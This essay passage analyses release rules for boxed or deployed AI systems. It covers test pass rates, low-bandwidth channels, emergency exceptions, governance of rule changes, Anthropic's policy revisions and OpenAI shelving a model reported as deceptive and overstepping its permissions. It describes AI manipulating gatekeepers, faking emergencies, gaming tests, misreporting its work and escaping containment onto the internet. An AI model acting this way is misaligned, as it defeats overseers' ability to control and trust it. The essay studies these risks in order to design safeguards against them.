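"Never release" scores zero in the table because a shut box does no good and no harm. *If Anyone Builds It*, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, observes that it would not be hard to build a harmless AI by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting no one near them. Such an AI is safe but useless. A gatekeeper who will never open the box, and never act on anything the AI tells her, likewise gets no benefit from the AI.

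The usual proposal is to keep the AI inside and ask it questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses the term "Oracle AI" for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper examines ways of controlling an Oracle AI and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that making use of an AI's abilities means losing the safety of the box. Its example is a gatekeeper called Alice, the only person the AI may talk to. If people want new technology from the AI, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand in order to build it. The AI can then act through her without persuading her to open the box.

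That conclusion seems too strong for answers that people can check. Suppose each answer is worth 1 to the laboratory, even from an unsafe AI, which has reason to be helpful so that people keep consulting it, and that an unsafe AI's answer has a probability h of causing as much harm as its release would. Acting on an answer is then worth 1 − 900h, which is positive if h is below about 0.11%. The risk might be that low for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line, but almost certainly not for the design of a machine that no human understands. *If Anyone Builds It* compares checking such a design to studying a device built by aliens who want to trick us.

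The form of the answer also matters. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022) treats every channel between researchers and a boxed AI as both a way for the researchers to learn and a way for the AI to manipulate them. It proposes opening a channel only if the expected benefit exceeds the risk, and starting with those that reveal the most per bit. Its test plan begins with automated tests that report only a percentage. A whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits, which leaves the AI almost no room to argue. If the AI passes, researchers run more detailed experiments, then examine its internal workings, first with coarse tools and finally with finer ones that look for deception.

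Under this plan, adding another expert to study the AI may make things worse if the AI is capable enough, because it could manipulate each additional person who reads its output. But a narrow channel doesn't prevent deception, since one bit is enough for a false "safe". The laboratory therefore still needs a test that unsafe AIs rarely pass.

If an AI fails, the laboratory can retrain it from scratch, fine-tune it or shelve it. Retraining from scratch differs from letting the same AI try again, because the new AI has its own chance of being safe. Fine-tuning costs less but, as *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* points out, may leave the AI's intention to escape intact. If the laboratory keeps adjusting an AI until it passes, it may only be teaching the AI to pass.

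The rule should also cover what happens to AIs that never pass. If an unsafe AI has a 1% chance of eventually escaping, keeping one that is 90% likely to be unsafe carries an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9. The laboratory would need more than nine useful answers, worth 1 each, to justify keeping it rather than deleting it. The value of zero for "never release" is therefore correct only if the box is perfect or the AI is deleted.

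### Emergencies and surprises

People who write a release policy in advance can't foresee every situation. A pandemic might break out that only a free AI could stop, or the AI might offer a kind of safety proof that nobody had thought of. An exception for such cases could save lives, but an unsafe AI could fake one to get released.

Even in an emergency, the laboratory should speed up the test rather than skip it, as long as there is time to run it. Suppose the emergency raises the value of releasing a safe AI to 10,000. Releasing an AI without testing it would then have an expected value of 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 100, which is positive, but using the test raises the expected value to 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 0.002 × 1,000, or about 498. The emergency makes a safe AI more valuable without making this AI any more likely to be safe.

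Some emergencies might leave no time. If that happens in one conversation out of 100, an exception for them gains an average of 1 per conversation. If unsafe AIs fake such an emergency in a share x of conversations, the exception also loses about 900x, so it is worth having only if x is below about 1 in 900. An AI with only a text channel would struggle to fake a pandemic, because the gatekeeper could call a hospital. It could much more easily fake a disaster that only a superhuman mind could foresee. The exception should therefore apply only if people who haven't talked to the AI have found the emergency for themselves. It should also exclude any disaster the AI could cause, because otherwise the AI could gain its release by threatening to cause one.

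A new kind of proof is usually less urgent. The gatekeeper can refuse for now and pass it to the people who maintain the rule, who can ask how often an unsafe AI could produce something like it. An unsafe AI would naturally suggest a test it could pass, so it would be sensible to try the test on other AIs first, including some known to be unsafe. If the proof was sound, a safe AI has spent some extra months in the box, which may be a serious loss, but the laboratory can still release it later.

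### Who may change the rule

The laboratory may also discover that its criterion was wrong. The test may measure politeness rather than safety, or fail safe AIs for some trivial reason. Somebody has to be able to correct this, so the policy should include a procedure for changing the test, but an AI that can't pass may be able to use that procedure to get the test changed in its favor.

Making the rule stricter by mistake does much less harm than loosening it by mistake. If the laboratory wrongly suspends the test in the table, it gives up 3.2 for each AI it would have tested, and it can restore the test the following week. If it wrongly adopts a test that 5% of unsafe AIs pass, it loses an average of 40 for each AI and can't undo the releases. It therefore makes sense to let almost anyone involved suspend releases at once, but to require several people and a long delay to loosen the criterion.

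The gatekeeper shouldn't be one of the people who can loosen the release policy. Otherwise the AI could persuade her to loosen it, and the policy would protect her no better than her own resolve. The people who can loosen the policy should avoid talking to the AI and rely on measurements it didn't supply. They could also apply any looser rule only to AIs that nobody has yet switched on. The AI in the box would then have little to gain by lobbying for a change, unless it cared about its successors.

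The people in charge also have to be willing to conclude that an AI has failed. If a failure means throwing away a year's work, they will be tempted to call the result ambiguous, even if no AI manipulates them.

### How one developer changed its standards

Anthropic ran into several of these problems. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the policy required the company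 to have stricter safeguards in place or pause.

The changelog in version 3.4 lists eight revisions, five of them between February and July 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the dangerous levels. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. These are drawbacks of fixing a test early. But requiring a good argument leaves more room for persuasion than setting a pass mark does, especially if AI systems do much of the research behind the argument. In that case, version 3.4 recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

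The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

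Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also trace how an exception grew. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to when any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

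The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's February revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy rests on trust, because the company can change its contents at any time. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and on balance they would rather it be honest about its constraints than make commitments it wouldn't keep.

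Anthropic's rule was always closer to a resolution than to a commitment, because the company could rewrite the rule it had to follow. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see what has changed but may have no time to object. A waiting period would give them that time, and would do little harm if the company could still tighten its rules immediately.

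A developer without a binding rule may still act cautiously. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But people can't count on such caution in advance the way they could count on a commitment.

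### A model that failed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, from NDTV Profit, adds that the model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

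OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards, so those standards had some force. The Free Press Journal, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't say which ones. Readers of that report therefore couldn't know whether OpenAI had chosen the pass mark before it saw the results.

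Astra's failure is also better evidence than a pass would have been, because an unsafe AI that wanted to get out and recognized the tests would have tried to pass them. The testers found Astra's deception, but a model that deceived them more skilfully might have reached the public.

### How deployment differs from opening a box

A commercial model has usually had some contact with the outside world before its release, so releasing it is unlike opening a sealed box. Anthropic notes that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but can now browse the web, run code, use computers and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. If Anyone Builds It calls the idea of boxing an AI "rather quaint" now that developers work so hard to connect their systems to the internet. It adds that even the computers used for training are online, and that developers'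 limits on what an AI's code can do regularly fail.

An AI may therefore get out without anyone deciding to release it. The Free Press Journal reported that two OpenAI models had escaped containment since July 2026, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that use external tools. A release rule does not protect against an escape like this, even if the gatekeeper always follows it.

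Developers also use their own models before releasing them to the public. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy says that sabotage by a misaligned AI is, for now, most likely to be a concern inside the major AI companies, where the AI might influence how they train its successors or the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. A company that waits until public release to apply its strictest test may apply it too late. The rule needs separate standards for internal use, access to tools and permission to act without supervision.

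However, a developer can often reverse a deployment by withdrawing the model, unless other people have downloaded it. If withdrawing an unsafe AI in time would cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, the gatekeeper in the example would need to be only 50% sure that the AI was safe, and the test would be worth using if fewer than 5.6% of unsafe AIs passed it. These looser standards are reasonable only if somebody would notice the harm in time, which a sabotaging AI would try to prevent.

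A developer also has competitors. In the AI-box example, keeping the box shut is worth 0 because the example assumes nothing else happens. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous AI, keeping the box shut may prevent very little harm, which weakens the case for refusing. But each developer that reasons this way gives the others the same excuse to release.

Version 3.4 deals with this by making some of Anthropic's promises depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall level of safety. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold.
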